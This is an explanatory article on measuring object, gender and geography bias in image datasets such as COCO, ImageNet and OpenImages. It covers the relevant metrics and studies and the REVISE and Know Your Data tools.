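# Object, gender and geography bias in visual datasets, and how each is detected

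## Image datasets and what counts as bias in them

A visual dataset is a collection of images, with any labels that come with them, used to train or test computer vision systems, which are programs that recognise objects, people and scenes in pictures. Bias in a visual dataset is, roughly, a gap between the mix of images it contains and the mix it ought to contain. For example, if nearly every airplane in a dataset fills the frame, a system trained on it gets little practice with airplanes that appear small, and a test on similar pictures will not reveal the weakness. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sorts such gaps into three dimensions (objects, people and geography) and presents an open-source tool, also called REVISE, to measure all three.

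### What a dataset holds

Most datasets hold annotations as well as images. An annotation is information attached to an image. The simplest kind is a label for the whole image, which records whether some object is present or absent. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the examples "there are cars in this image" and "there are no tigers." A bounding box adds a location. It is the smallest rectangle that contains all the visible parts of one object, stored as a position, a width and a height. Some datasets also include the object's outline.

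Other annotations are looser. A caption describes the picture in words. Tags are keywords, usually chosen by the photographer, and may name a mood or a holiday rather than anything visible. Coordinates give the latitude and longitude where someone took the picture.

A dataset's annotations limit what anyone can measure. For example, bounding boxes make it possible to compute the apparent size of airplanes, while counting the images from Kenya requires coordinates or some substitute for them.

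### Where the images come from

ImageNet's builders collected candidate images by searching several engines for nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and for their translations into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid online workers then confirmed or rejected the name already attached to each image, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that they were not offered an alternative. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the dataset held 14.2 million images under 21,841 concepts by August 2014. Most research uses a subset made for a yearly competition, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" usually means the 2012 version of that subset.

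A search engine query for "dog" tends to return large dogs in the centre of the frame, as Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) observed in *Microsoft COCO*. For their dataset, COCO, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned more cluttered, everyday scenes. COCO has 328,000 images, with outlines around 2.5 million objects of 91 everyday types and five written captions per image. Its images have an average of 7.7 labelled objects, compared with 3.0 in the part of ImageNet meant for locating objects.

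*The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes how the OpenImages team at Google collected images without using search queries. The team started with every Flickr image that carried a particular free-use licence in November 2015, then removed unsuitable pictures, near-duplicates and anything that also appeared elsewhere on the internet, which left 9.2 million images. Because no person could check each image for 19,794 possible labels, image classifiers proposed labels and people accepted or rejected them. Trained annotators also drew 15.4 million bounding boxes for 600 kinds of object. A label that nobody checked counts as unknown, not as absent, so a count of doughnuts in OpenImages includes only those that this procedure put in front of a person.

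YFCC100M (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) is a larger and rawer dataset of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that users uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Users tagged 68.6 million of the photos, and 48.4 million have coordinates, partly because the team deliberately included as many geotagged photos as it could. To check whether the collection was representative, the team compared it with a random sample of 100 million other Flickr uploads. The shares of visual concepts, cameras, dates and countries differed by only 0.02% on average. Because the comparison was only with other Flickr uploads, it doesn't show whether Flickr's users photograph the world evenly.

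*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is a driving dataset from a narrower group of contributors. Its 100,000 forty-second videos come from drivers in the United States, mostly in populous areas such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Each video has location data, and one frame per video has bounding boxes for ten kinds of object and tags for weather, type of scene and time of day.

LAION-5B is a much larger, web-scale dataset, meaning that software automatically gathered its hundreds of millions or billions of image and caption pairs. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) took images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and paired each with its alt-text, the description a web page provides for blind visitors using screen readers or for when the image does not load. Alt-text varies in quality. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that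 many websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for writing it.

To discard bad image-text pairs, the LAION team used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar items. The team compared each pair's embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. It dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, so CLIP scores rather than human reviewers determined which images stayed. Schuhmann and colleagues themselves advised against using the resulting dataset in deployed systems without a careful check for bias. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the organisation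 behind the dataset released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were discovered.

### Objects, people and places

Object bias concerns which things a dataset shows, how often, at what size and in what surroundings. Wang and colleagues found that 77% of the airplanes in COCO fall into the largest of five size classes, while each class holds 20% of the dataset's objects overall. This is because COCO has more pictures of airplanes close up on the ground than far away in the sky, even though its builders deliberately tried to avoid large, centred objects.

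Gender bias concerns how a dataset portrays women and men. In COCO, images of women more often show furniture, appliances and indoor scenes such as shops and restaurants, while images of men more often show sports fields, snow and vehicles. This finding relies on labels of perceived gender, which other people assign from appearance, so they may not match how the person identifies.

Geography bias concerns which parts of the world a dataset shows. YFCC100M has images from nearly everywhere, but after adjusting for population, Wang and colleagues found the United States heavily over-represented and Africa "very sparsely represented."

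Object, gender and geography bias overlap. Kitchens differ between countries, and so do the people likely to be photographed in them, so a dataset with few images from a region also has few images of that region's objects and people.

### Three targets

"Over-represented" makes sense only against a target distribution, the mix of images a dataset is supposed to have. There are at least three candidates.

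Bias in an image dataset can be measured against three different targets. The first is the real world, where a few things are very common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. SUN, a dataset of labelled scenes, keeps that pattern. Lin and colleagues counted 20,213 walls in it and 276 floor lamps. The second target is equal shares, with about the same number of images in every category however common it is in life. ImageNet's competition subset comes fairly close, with between 732 and 1,300 training images per category in the 2012 version. The third target is the setting where the system will be used. In the driving dataset BDD100K, 10% of the New York images are tagged "snowy", against 0.3% of those from Northern California. Neither figure is wrong, but a driving system trained only on the Californian images would be poorly prepared for a New York winter.

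Whether a dataset counts as biased can depend on what it is meant to represent. Suppose a dataset of street images, each showing one vehicle, has the same mix of vehicles as traffic across the whole country. That mix is unbiased as a sample of national traffic, but biased towards cars if the dataset's owner wants to train a delivery robot for a city centre with few cars.

| Vehicle | Images in the dataset | Target: the country's traffic | Target: equal shares | Target: the robot's city centre |
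|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 900 | 900 | 400 | 480 |
| Bus | 180 | 180 | 400 | 60 |
| Bicycle | 120 | 120 | 400 | 660 |

The dataset has no skew relative to the country's traffic. It has fewer than half the buses it would need to represent each type of vehicle equally. It has three times too many buses for the robot, and less than a fifth of the bicycles it should have for that use.

A dataset that matches the world, or the place of use, makes a model accurate on average, but it may contain too few examples of small groups. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical dataset covering adults aged 18 to 60, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even a perfect random sample contains few pregnant people, so a model has less data to learn from in their case. This is a reason to collect extra examples of small groups, but it does not settle what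 to do about gender, because a dataset that accurately reflects present-day occupations would reproduce their inequality. Wang and colleagues doubt that parity in every category is the right aim either, and they leave it to the user to decide which of the patterns their tool finds are a problem.

European law leans towards judging bias by the place where a system will be used. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as amended (European Commission, *Article 10*), requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take account of the specific geographical setting in which the system will operate. As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses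 listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

### The statistics behind the findings

Many findings about dataset bias compare two groups of images, and a difference between two averages means little without a sense of scale. An effect size supplies one. The usual version, Cohen's d, is

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

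where the standard deviation measures how far individual values typically stray from their own group's average. Suppose men fill 30% of the frame on average and women 20%, and individual pictures stray by about 20 percentage points. Then d is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Researchers usually call a difference between two groups statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ. In very large datasets, even tiny differences can be significant. With a million images in each group, a d of 0.01, which no viewer would notice, is significant, but with 50 images in each group, a d of 0.3 is not. Testing many differences also makes false positives more likely. Someone who compares women and men across 80 kinds of object,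 none of which really differs, should expect about four "significant" results unless they correct for the number of tests.

Rank correlation measures whether two lists put the same items in the same order. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). The common version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and S adds up the squared differences between each item's two ranks. Take four countries, ranked by population and by number of images, with only the top two swapped. S is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. Since only the order counts, one enormous country cannot dominate the result. For the same reason, ρ is silent about how large the gaps are.

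AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a classifier separates two groups. If a program scores every image for how likely it is to show a woman, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image of a woman scores higher than a randomly chosen image of a man. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If a program that sees only the backgrounds reaches 80%, the backgrounds of the two groups differ systematically, but the difference can't be identified from the AUC alone.

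### Measuring the dataset and measuring the model

All of this can describe a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Shahbazi and colleagues treat representation bias as a property of the data, whatever its later use. In a model audit, by contrast, auditors test a finished system, for instance to see whether it recognises household objects as reliably in Nigeria as in Norway. An audit can expose a failure without identifying its cause. Counting what a dataset contains can reveal a likely cause early, while it is still possible to collect more images, but it cannot establish that a failure will follow.

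Yu and colleagues found that training a detector on the same kind of scene it will be tested on does not always give the best results. They trained the same object detector on different sets of 30,000 BDD100K images and scored it by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The detector trained only on daytime images scored 30.6 by day and 23.6 on the rest, much as one would expect. But on non-city scenes, a detector trained only on non-city images scored 24.3, while one trained only on city streets scored 26.5, perhaps because city streets contain more objects to learn from. Choosing between these training sets only by their shares of city and non-city images would have led to the worse detector for non-city scenes.

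The two kinds of measurement are also not fully separate in practice. To find out where people and objects appear, REVISE uses a trained network to name the type of scene in each image, and that network makes mistakes and may have its own biases.

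## 2011 to 2019: the first measurements

Between 2011 and 2019, separate groups of researchers worked out how to measure object bias, then gender and geography bias. Most of them trained a model or used an existing one, and treated its predictions and mistakes as evidence about the images.

### Guessing which dataset an image came from

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, its accuracy would be no better than chance. They trained the classifier on 1,000 random images from each of twelve popular datasets, using rough summaries of each image, such as a thumbnail 32 pixels wide or a tally of the directions in which its edges run. They then tested it on 300 new images from each dataset, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

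The best classifier named the correct dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest number of training images. Most people in the researchers' own laboratories got more than 75% right when they saw the three most distinctive images from each dataset.

Some of the differences between datasets reflect what they were made for. COIL-100, for example, shows household objects against a black background, while other datasets contain whole scenes. To remove such differences, Torralba and Efros cropped just the cars from images in five datasets. The classifier still named the right dataset for 61% of the cars, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars and PASCAL VOC had cars from unusual angles. In LabelMe, small objects often hid part of the car.

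A high score proves that datasets differ, but it doesn't identify the difference or establish that it matters. A classifier could score just as well by recognising each dataset's image compression as by recognising its choice of cars. The score also depends on the classifier. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with a partly different set of twelve datasets and found that features from a neural network separated them much better than older features did. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, reached 84.7% accuracy on three large web collections. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers now also play the game with driving images, brain scans and text.

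### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To find out whether the differences matter, Torralba and Efros trained a program on one dataset and tested it on others. They used six datasets with bounding boxes around cars and people. In the simpler of their two tasks, the program had to decide whether an image contained a car. For each dataset, they trained it on 500 images with cars and 2,000 without, then tested it on 50 images with cars and 1,000 without from each of the six. They scored it by average precision, out of 100.

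| Training dataset | Score on the same dataset | Average score on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

The Caltech-101 classifier was nearly perfect on Caltech-101 and poor elsewhere, so it had learned to recognise that dataset's cars rather than cars in general. The small drop for PASCAL VOC is harder to interpret because PASCAL VOC is a difficult test. A classifier trained on it scored higher on ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC than on PASCAL VOC. When the task was to recognise people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 63% better on the other datasets than on its own, mainly because people in Caltech-101 and MSRC were easy to recognise. The percentage therefore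 depends on both how unusual the training images are and how difficult the test images are.

Tommasi and colleagues had another complaint, which was that a percentage hides the starting level. A 75% drop from a score of 100 is not the same as a 75% drop from a score of 25. They proposed a measure based on the gap itself:

CD = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(S − M) ÷ 100))

where S is the score on the training dataset's own test images and M is the average score on the other datasets. A CD of 0.5 means no gap, and since the gap can't exceed 100 points, CD can't exceed about 0.73. The two measures can disagree. A cow recogniser trained on the dataset ETH80 fell from about 30 to 2, a drop of 93%, while one trained on MSRCORID fell from about 53 to 9, a drop of 82%. The percentages make ETH80 look worse, but CD is 0.57 for ETH80 and 0.61 for MSRCORID, because the second recogniser lost more points.

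Torralba and Efros suspected several causes of bias. Dataset builders select certain kinds of image, photographers tend to shoot an object in the same way (nearly all the mugs in a Google image search had the handle on the right), and annotators use different names for the same thing. They thought the most neglected cause was the negative set, the images that teach a program what is *not* a boat, for instance. If none of those images show water, the program can learn to find boats by looking for water.

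Torralba and Efros tested car detectors on each dataset's own cars but drew the non-car images from all six datasets. The average precision of the detector trained on SUN09 fell from 67.6 to 53.8, and detectors trained on LabelMe and PASCAL VOC lost 18% and 16%. These detectors had not been trained to distinguish cars from some of the things in the other datasets. The ImageNet detector lost nothing, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the variety of ImageNet's non-car images. Tommasi and colleagues later found that neural-network features did not remove the problem.

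Torralba and Efros also calculated exchange rates between datasets. When they tested car detectors on PASCAL VOC, one LabelMe training example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC example. Someone with 1,250 PASCAL VOC examples would need to add about 50,000 LabelMe examples to raise average precision by perhaps 10 points. Every rate they calculated between two different datasets was below 1.

These tests all compare datasets with one another. Torralba and Efros would have preferred to compare each dataset with the real visual world, but any sample of that world would be another dataset, and might be biased too. The tests therefore can't detect a skew that all the datasets share. If all six have few pictures from Africa, a car classifier could do equally well on each of them and still fail on pictures from Lagos.

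### Object size and detector errors

Cross-dataset tests show that something about the training images harms a model, but not which property is responsible. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) examined one property at a time, including size, viewpoint and how much of the object is hidden behind something else. It studied two families of detector, both among the best at the time, on the roughly 10,000 Flickr images of PASCAL VOC 2007.

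To study size, they ranked the bounding boxes within each category by area. The smallest 10% were "extra-small", the next 20% "small", the middle 40% "medium", the next 20% "large" and the top 10% "extra-large". A "small" airplane was therefore small only relative to other airplanes.

Ordinary average precision can't compare these groups fairly, because it depends on how many objects a group contains. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct:

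precision = R × N ÷ (R × N + F)

where R is the share of objects found, N is the number of objects and F is the number of false alarms. Suppose a detector finds half the objects and raises 100 false alarms. With 1,000 objects its precision is 500 ÷ 600, or 83%, but with 100 objects it is 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. Hoiem and his co-authors replaced N with the same constant, about 743, for every group.

The two detectors scored 0.02 and 0.00 on extra-small airplanes, 0.76 and 0.64 on large ones, and 0.35 and 0.11 on extra-large ones. Very large objects are hard to detect because they often extend past the edge of the image or appear from an unusual angle. Across the seven categories examined closely, the detectors missed nearly all extra-small objects, and about half of all missed objects were in the smallest 30%. Size was the best single predictor of whether a detector missed an object, but it accounted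 for only 20% of the uncertainty. Better detection of small objects could have raised average precision by roughly 0.17. Perfect handling of partly hidden objects would have added 0.05 or less, because heavily hidden objects are rare in the dataset.

These scores come from 2012 detectors and don't prove that the training images caused the errors. A tiny airplane is hard to find with any training data because it covers few pixels. But the detectors also did best on common cases. One was almost twice as accurate on airplanes in the standard side view as on airplanes overall. Both found slightly hidden tables more easily than fully visible ones, presumably because chairs and dishes usually hide part of a table. This is a good reason to count the sizes and views in a dataset, as with COCO's airplanes.

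### Gender: counting who does what

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured how often women and men appear with particular activities and objects, and whether a trained model exaggerates the pattern. For activities, it used imSitu, a dataset that labels each image with the activity, who is doing it and with what. The study kept 212 activities that people perform, with about 60,000 images.

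To measure bias in objects, "Men Also Like Shopping" (2017) used COCO, which has no gender labels, so the researchers took gender from the captions. They labeled an image "man" or "woman" if any of its five captions contained that word. They removed images whose captions mentioned both, and dropped objects that rarely appeared with people, which left 66 kinds of object.

Their bias score is a simple share:

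b(activity, women) = images of the activity with a woman ÷ images of the activity with a woman or a man

Women are the cooks in 66% of imSitu's training images of cooking, so the score for women is 0.66. A model trained on imSitu then labelled new images, and it gave the cook's gender as female in 84% of those it labelled as cooking. The amplification is 0.84 − 0.66, or 0.18. The paper's abstract describes the same result as a disparity that grows from 33% to 68%, which are the gaps between women's and men's shares (66 minus 33, then 84 minus 16).

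To summarise a whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues averaged these differences:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ |O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

Here b\* is the score in the training images, b̃ is the score in the model's predictions, and |O| is the number of activities or objects. The sum covers only the pairs of activity (or object) o and gender g for which b\* is above 0.5. The calculation doesn't require correct labels for the new images, but it assumes they have the same mix of people and activities as the training images.

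| | imSitu activities | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
| Share that leans towards men | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Share with a score of at least 0.7 | 47.0% (for either gender) | 37.9% (for men) |
| Share that the model amplified | 45.8% | 65.7% |
| Mean amplification, development images | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Mean amplification, test images | 0.042 | 0.040 |

Researchers set aside development images to check a model while they are still working on it. For COCO, the paper's results table gives 0.032 rather than 0.036, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the overall finding.

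The averages are modest, and the model amplified the bias in fewer than half of the imSitu activities, but some individual changes were much larger. Men made up 40% of the people serving in the training images, but 12% in the model's predictions. For the activity "tuning", men's share rose from 88% to 100%. Amplification also tended to be larger for activities and objects that were already very skewed. Among those with a score above 0.7, it averaged 0.072 in imSitu and 0.081 in COCO.

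Zhao and colleagues also built a correction that adjusts a model's predictions for a whole batch of images until each gender share is close to its share in the training data. On COCO's test images, this reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.021 with almost no loss of accuracy.

### The objection to the amplification measure

In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky argued that the 2017 formula can get the direction of bias amplification wrong. Both also worked on REVISE.

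Their main example is the oven. In the COCO images that Zhao and colleagues used, men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1, so an object with no connection to gender would appear with a man about 71% of the time. Ovens appear with a man 56% of the time. Because 56% is more than half, the 2017 formula treats ovens as a men's object, although they appear with women more often than chance would predict. The model exaggerated this link with women, so men's share of its predicted ovens fell by 10 percentage points, which the formula counted as a reduction in bias (−0.10).

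The same problem affects the finding that 86.6% of COCO's objects lean towards men. Much of that figure comes from the dataset having more men than women. If men make up 71% of the images overall, an object with a men's share of 65% is linked to women. Zhao and colleagues used equal shares as their target, while Wang and Russakovsky compare each object with the dataset's own gender mix. Either can be reasonable, but a surplus of men in the whole dataset needs a different remedy from a surplus of women in images of a particular object, such as ovens.

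Another complaint was that equally serious errors can get very different scores. Suppose a dataset has 50 women, 40 of them painting, and 50 men, 10 of them painting, and two models each make ten mistakes that fit the stereotype. The first model labels all the women correctly but misses the ten men who are painting, so women's share of the predicted painters rises from 80% to 100%, an amplification of 0.2. The second labels all the men correctly but labels the ten women who aren't painting as painting, so women's share rises only to 50 out of 60, or 83%, an amplification of 0.033.

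The 2017 formula also can't distinguish wrongly reporting a keyboard in an image of a man from wrongly reporting a man in an image with a keyboard. In COCO, men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky checked the predictions against the correct labels and found that the model reported too few keyboards in images of men (0.20% of them, when 0.32% had one). But it reported a man in 78% of the images with keyboards, when only 70% showed a man, so the fault was in how it predicted gender.

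Their revised measure gives two separate numbers. For each gender and each object, they calculate one of two differences:

- gender to object: Δ = P(model reports the object, given the gender) − P(object is present, given the gender)
- object to gender: Δ = P(model reports the gender, given the object) − P(gender is present, given the object)

If the gender and the object appear together in the training data more often than by chance, meaning P(gender and object) > P(gender) × P(object), they add Δ. Otherwise they subtract it. They then average over all pairs. In the painting example, both models get a gender-to-object score of 0.1.

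Wang and Russakovsky compared the 2017 measure with the revised one using models trained on COCO images in which people were partly or completely masked. The 2017 measure rose from 0.010 with no mask to 0.019 with a full mask, suggesting an overall increase in bias. The revised measure separated two opposite trends. The gender-to-object score fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005, because less of the person was visible. The object-to-gender score rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had to predict gender from the surroundings.

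Much of the original COCO result also depended on the model's cut-off for reporting a man. Zhao and colleagues' model reported a man in 75.6% of images, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the cut-off to make the two figures match, amplification by the 2017 formula fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a bigger improvement than the purpose-built correction had achieved. This weakens the claim that the model had learned to exaggerate the skew in the training images, though the skew itself is no smaller.

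Unlike the 2017 formula, the revised measure needs correct labels for the test images. It gives a perfectly accurate model a score of zero however skewed the dataset is, so it can't be used to judge the dataset. Scores also change when the same model is retrained from a different random start, even if accuracy barely changes. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend training the model several times and reporting an error range. Of 48 fairness papers they checked, 25 reported results without one.

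Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, found another gap in the 2017 and 2021 measures. They tested models on a part of COCO that they had balanced so that each of 12 objects appeared equally often with women and men. Both measures gave zero, even though the models were using unlabelled background objects, such as ski poles, to guess gender. They proposed an alternative based on how well a separate program can predict gender from object labels, or object labels from gender. It detected the problem, but it gives only an overall figure and can't single out one object.

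They also accept that the 2021 measure is sometimes better. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and a quarter of each group is hired, the 2021 measure treats the data as unbiased, while theirs treats it as biased because the counts are unequal. For combinations of objects, *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) reports that average amplification was at least as large for groups of two or more attributes as when single attributes were included.

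### Geography: where the images come from

Neither ImageNet nor OpenImages recorded which country each image came from. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues inferred locations from the text around the images and from metadata attached to website URLs. They could assign a country to about 2 million of the 9 million images in OpenImages, and to a smaller share of the 14 million in ImageNet.

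| | OpenImages | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 45% |
| India | 2% | 2.1% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the OpenImages pictures with a known location. The team acknowledged that the pictures without one may have a different mix. Still, the missing locations would have to be extremely uneven to explain the small shares from India and China, the world's two most populous countries.

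The team then tested whether models trained on these datasets did worse on images from elsewhere. They asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures from their own communities that matched certain labels. The team also gathered web images of people from 15 countries, using the same kind of location clues and an image classifier to pick out subjects such as bridegrooms and police officers.

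For each picture, they recorded the probability a model gave to the correct label. Both models gave the Hyderabad bridegrooms far lower probabilities than the bridegrooms in the standard test sets. The ImageNet model often labelled them as chain mail. In the web images, the OpenImages model was consistently confident about American and Australian bridegrooms, and much less consistently so about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. For some other labels, the results were similar across countries.

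The paper plots these results without giving accuracy figures, so it shows that performance dropped but not by how much. The drop may be larger than the plots show, because the workers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, and a classifier also selected the images from the 15 countries. Both steps made pictures that classifiers can't recognise less likely to enter the test.

The cause of the errors is also uncertain. Most of the wrong labels for the Hyderabad bridegrooms were kinds of clothing, which suggests that unfamiliar wedding clothes caused the errors. But when the team mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the model, the map highlighted the face in every case they examined.

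### Household photographs sorted by income

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) measured the gap using Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. Photographers took pictures of the same everyday things in each home, such as soap, stoves and toothbrushes. After removing abstract categories like "most loved item", the team had 20,455 images in 117 categories.

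Each home also has an estimate of its monthly consumption in US dollars, adjusted for local prices. *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) explains that consumption is a better guide than income to long-term living standards because households even it out by saving and borrowing.

DeVries and colleagues tested the image-recognition services that Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM were selling in February 2019, plus one model trained only on public data. Each system gave five guesses per photograph, and human annotators judged whether any matched the correct category. Accuracy was about 10% lower for photographs from homes with a monthly income below $50 than for those from homes with more than $3,500. All six systems had the same pattern. Average accuracy was also about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia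 or Burkina Faso.

For example, all six systems identified a bar of soap from a home in Nepal as food, with guesses that included cheese, bread and spam. For soap in a pump bottle beside a sink in a British home, one system's guesses included "soap dispenser" and others identified the sink or tap. Some objects looked different in poorer homes, and others were in unexpected places, as toothbrushes were in homes without a bathroom.

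Because poor households are concentrated in certain countries, differences between countries might have explained the income gap. To check, the team repeated the analysis using only the 2,221 photographs from India. Accuracy still rose with income, so country alone did not explain the gap.

Some of the gap may come from Dollar Street's labels, which sometimes name an object by its purpose. A pot that keeps food cool in a poor home can be labeled "refrigerator", and a system that answers "pot" is then counted as wrong. The annotators were also all in the United States, though the team's own checks suggested that this made little difference.

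DeVries and colleagues blamed the services' mistakes on two features of training datasets. First, they looked up the locations of Flickr images in ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages, and found few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. Second, dataset builders usually start from English words, and a Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns very different pictures from a search in English. Both explanations are plausible, but the companies' training data was not public, so they could not connect a particular service's mistakes to particular missing images. Later researchers built larger tests by collecting photographs region by region.

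### One dimension at a time

Each of these studies measured only one kind of bias, even when its subject involved another. Shankar and colleagues compared images of bridegrooms by country, but did not examine how the datasets portrayed men and women in each country. Zhao and colleagues counted women in kitchens without knowing where the images were taken.

Several of the measurements also needed a trained model, so it is hard to tell whether a fault lies in the images or the model. A better classifier can raise the score in the dataset-guessing game even if the datasets stay the same, and a different cut-off almost eliminated COCO's measured gender amplification. The bias score and the country shares avoid this problem because they need only annotations or locations.

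Some general-purpose tools had similar limits. According to Wang and colleagues, IBM's AI Fairness 360 tested a dataset for bias by first training a model on it, and Amazon's SageMaker Clarify examined how data represented people but not objects or geography. Wang's team designed REVISE to work directly from a dataset's images and annotations.

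## 2020 to 2021: measuring object frequency, size and context

Angelina Wang, Arvind Narayanan and Olga Russakovsky of Princeton University published the tool REVISE (REvealing VIsual biaSEs) in April 2020. Dataset builders can use it while they are still collecting images, because they don't have to train a model first.

### How the tool works

The user supplies images and annotations in a standard format. All the object measurements need labels for individual objects, and some also need bounding boxes.

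REVISE runs in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text, code and charts. Users can sort the results with menus, for instance by p-value, and change how many examples a chart shows. To protect privacy, all calculations run on the user's own computer. Wang and colleagues found that new users struggled most with getting their dataset into the right format, so they added a script that checks the format and describes any errors. The tool can also produce a PDF summary of the main findings.

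Most datasets lack some of the information REVISE needs, such as the type of scene in each image. REVISE fills these gaps with models that other researchers trained: one to recognise scenes, one to compare the appearance of objects and one to detect the language of captions. Because these models can be biased themselves, Wang and colleagues advise users to check surprising results by hand.

The team, which had grown to nine people, released an extended version in July 2021, and a journal published it in 2022. It keeps the same six object measurements and adds automatic grouping of object labels and effect sizes for one measurement. Most of the other additions concern people and geography.

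Users of REVISE have to judge whether a discrepancy is innocuous or a sign of something deeper, a step that Russakovsky called "very hard to automate" in Princeton University's *Tool helps clear biases from computer vision* (2020). The tool computed every measurement automatically, but the researchers picked out the results they found interesting to publish. Their examples therefore show what REVISE can find, but not what share of its output is useful.

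### Google's Know Your Data

Google introduced a similar tool, Know Your Data, in 2021. Users can filter and group a dataset's images and see which annotations tend to appear together. The tool also adds labels from Cloud Vision, Google's commercial image-recognition service.

Díaz and Denton (2021), in *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data*, applied it to the captions in COCO. For each pair of words, the tool compares the number of times they appear together with the number expected by chance:

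ratio = observed count ÷ expected count

where the expected count is the number of captions with one word, times the number with the other, divided by the total number of captions. For example, "attractive" appeared with words for men 12 times, when chance would predict about 60, a ratio of 0.2.

Users can also click on a pair of words to see the images that contain both, which sometimes changes how they interpret the number. Díaz and Denton found several locomotives but no older people in the images with both "old" and "running". The two words appeared together less often than chance would predict, which might suggest a shortage of active older people to someone who hadn't seen the images.

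The main practical difference between the tools is which datasets they accept. Know Your Data covered only a small set of image datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, a Google-supported catalogue. REVISE accepts any image dataset on the user's computer, including a private or unfinished one, so a team can run REVISE, collect more images and run it again.

Neither tool shows signs of recent development. The public code page for Google PAIR's *Know Your Data* (2021) is archived and last changed in October 2022, but it holds only the website's code and the user documentation, so the tool itself may have changed since. The code for REVISE, by Wang and colleagues, last changed on 19 August 2022, according to an index of open-source projects that last checked it in November 2024. REVISE has a permissive licence, so others can still adapt the code.

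### Counts and supercategories

The simplest measurement in REVISE is the number of objects with each label, which users can compare with their target distribution. REVISE also compares each object with others in its supercategory, a broader group such as "appliance".

The two comparisons can give opposite results. In COCO, ovens and refrigerators are rarer than the median type of object, but Wang and colleagues found that each is about twice as common as the average appliance. Toasters are under-represented even among appliances. Finding more ovens would therefore help someone who wants equal numbers of every object, but someone who wants a balanced set of appliances should start with toasters.

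Comparisons within a small supercategory need care because one rare type can pull down the average. If three types of appliance have 1,000 examples each and a fourth has none, the average is 750, and each of the three common types appears over-represented by a third. In that case, the remedy is to add examples of the missing appliance rather than remove examples of the others.

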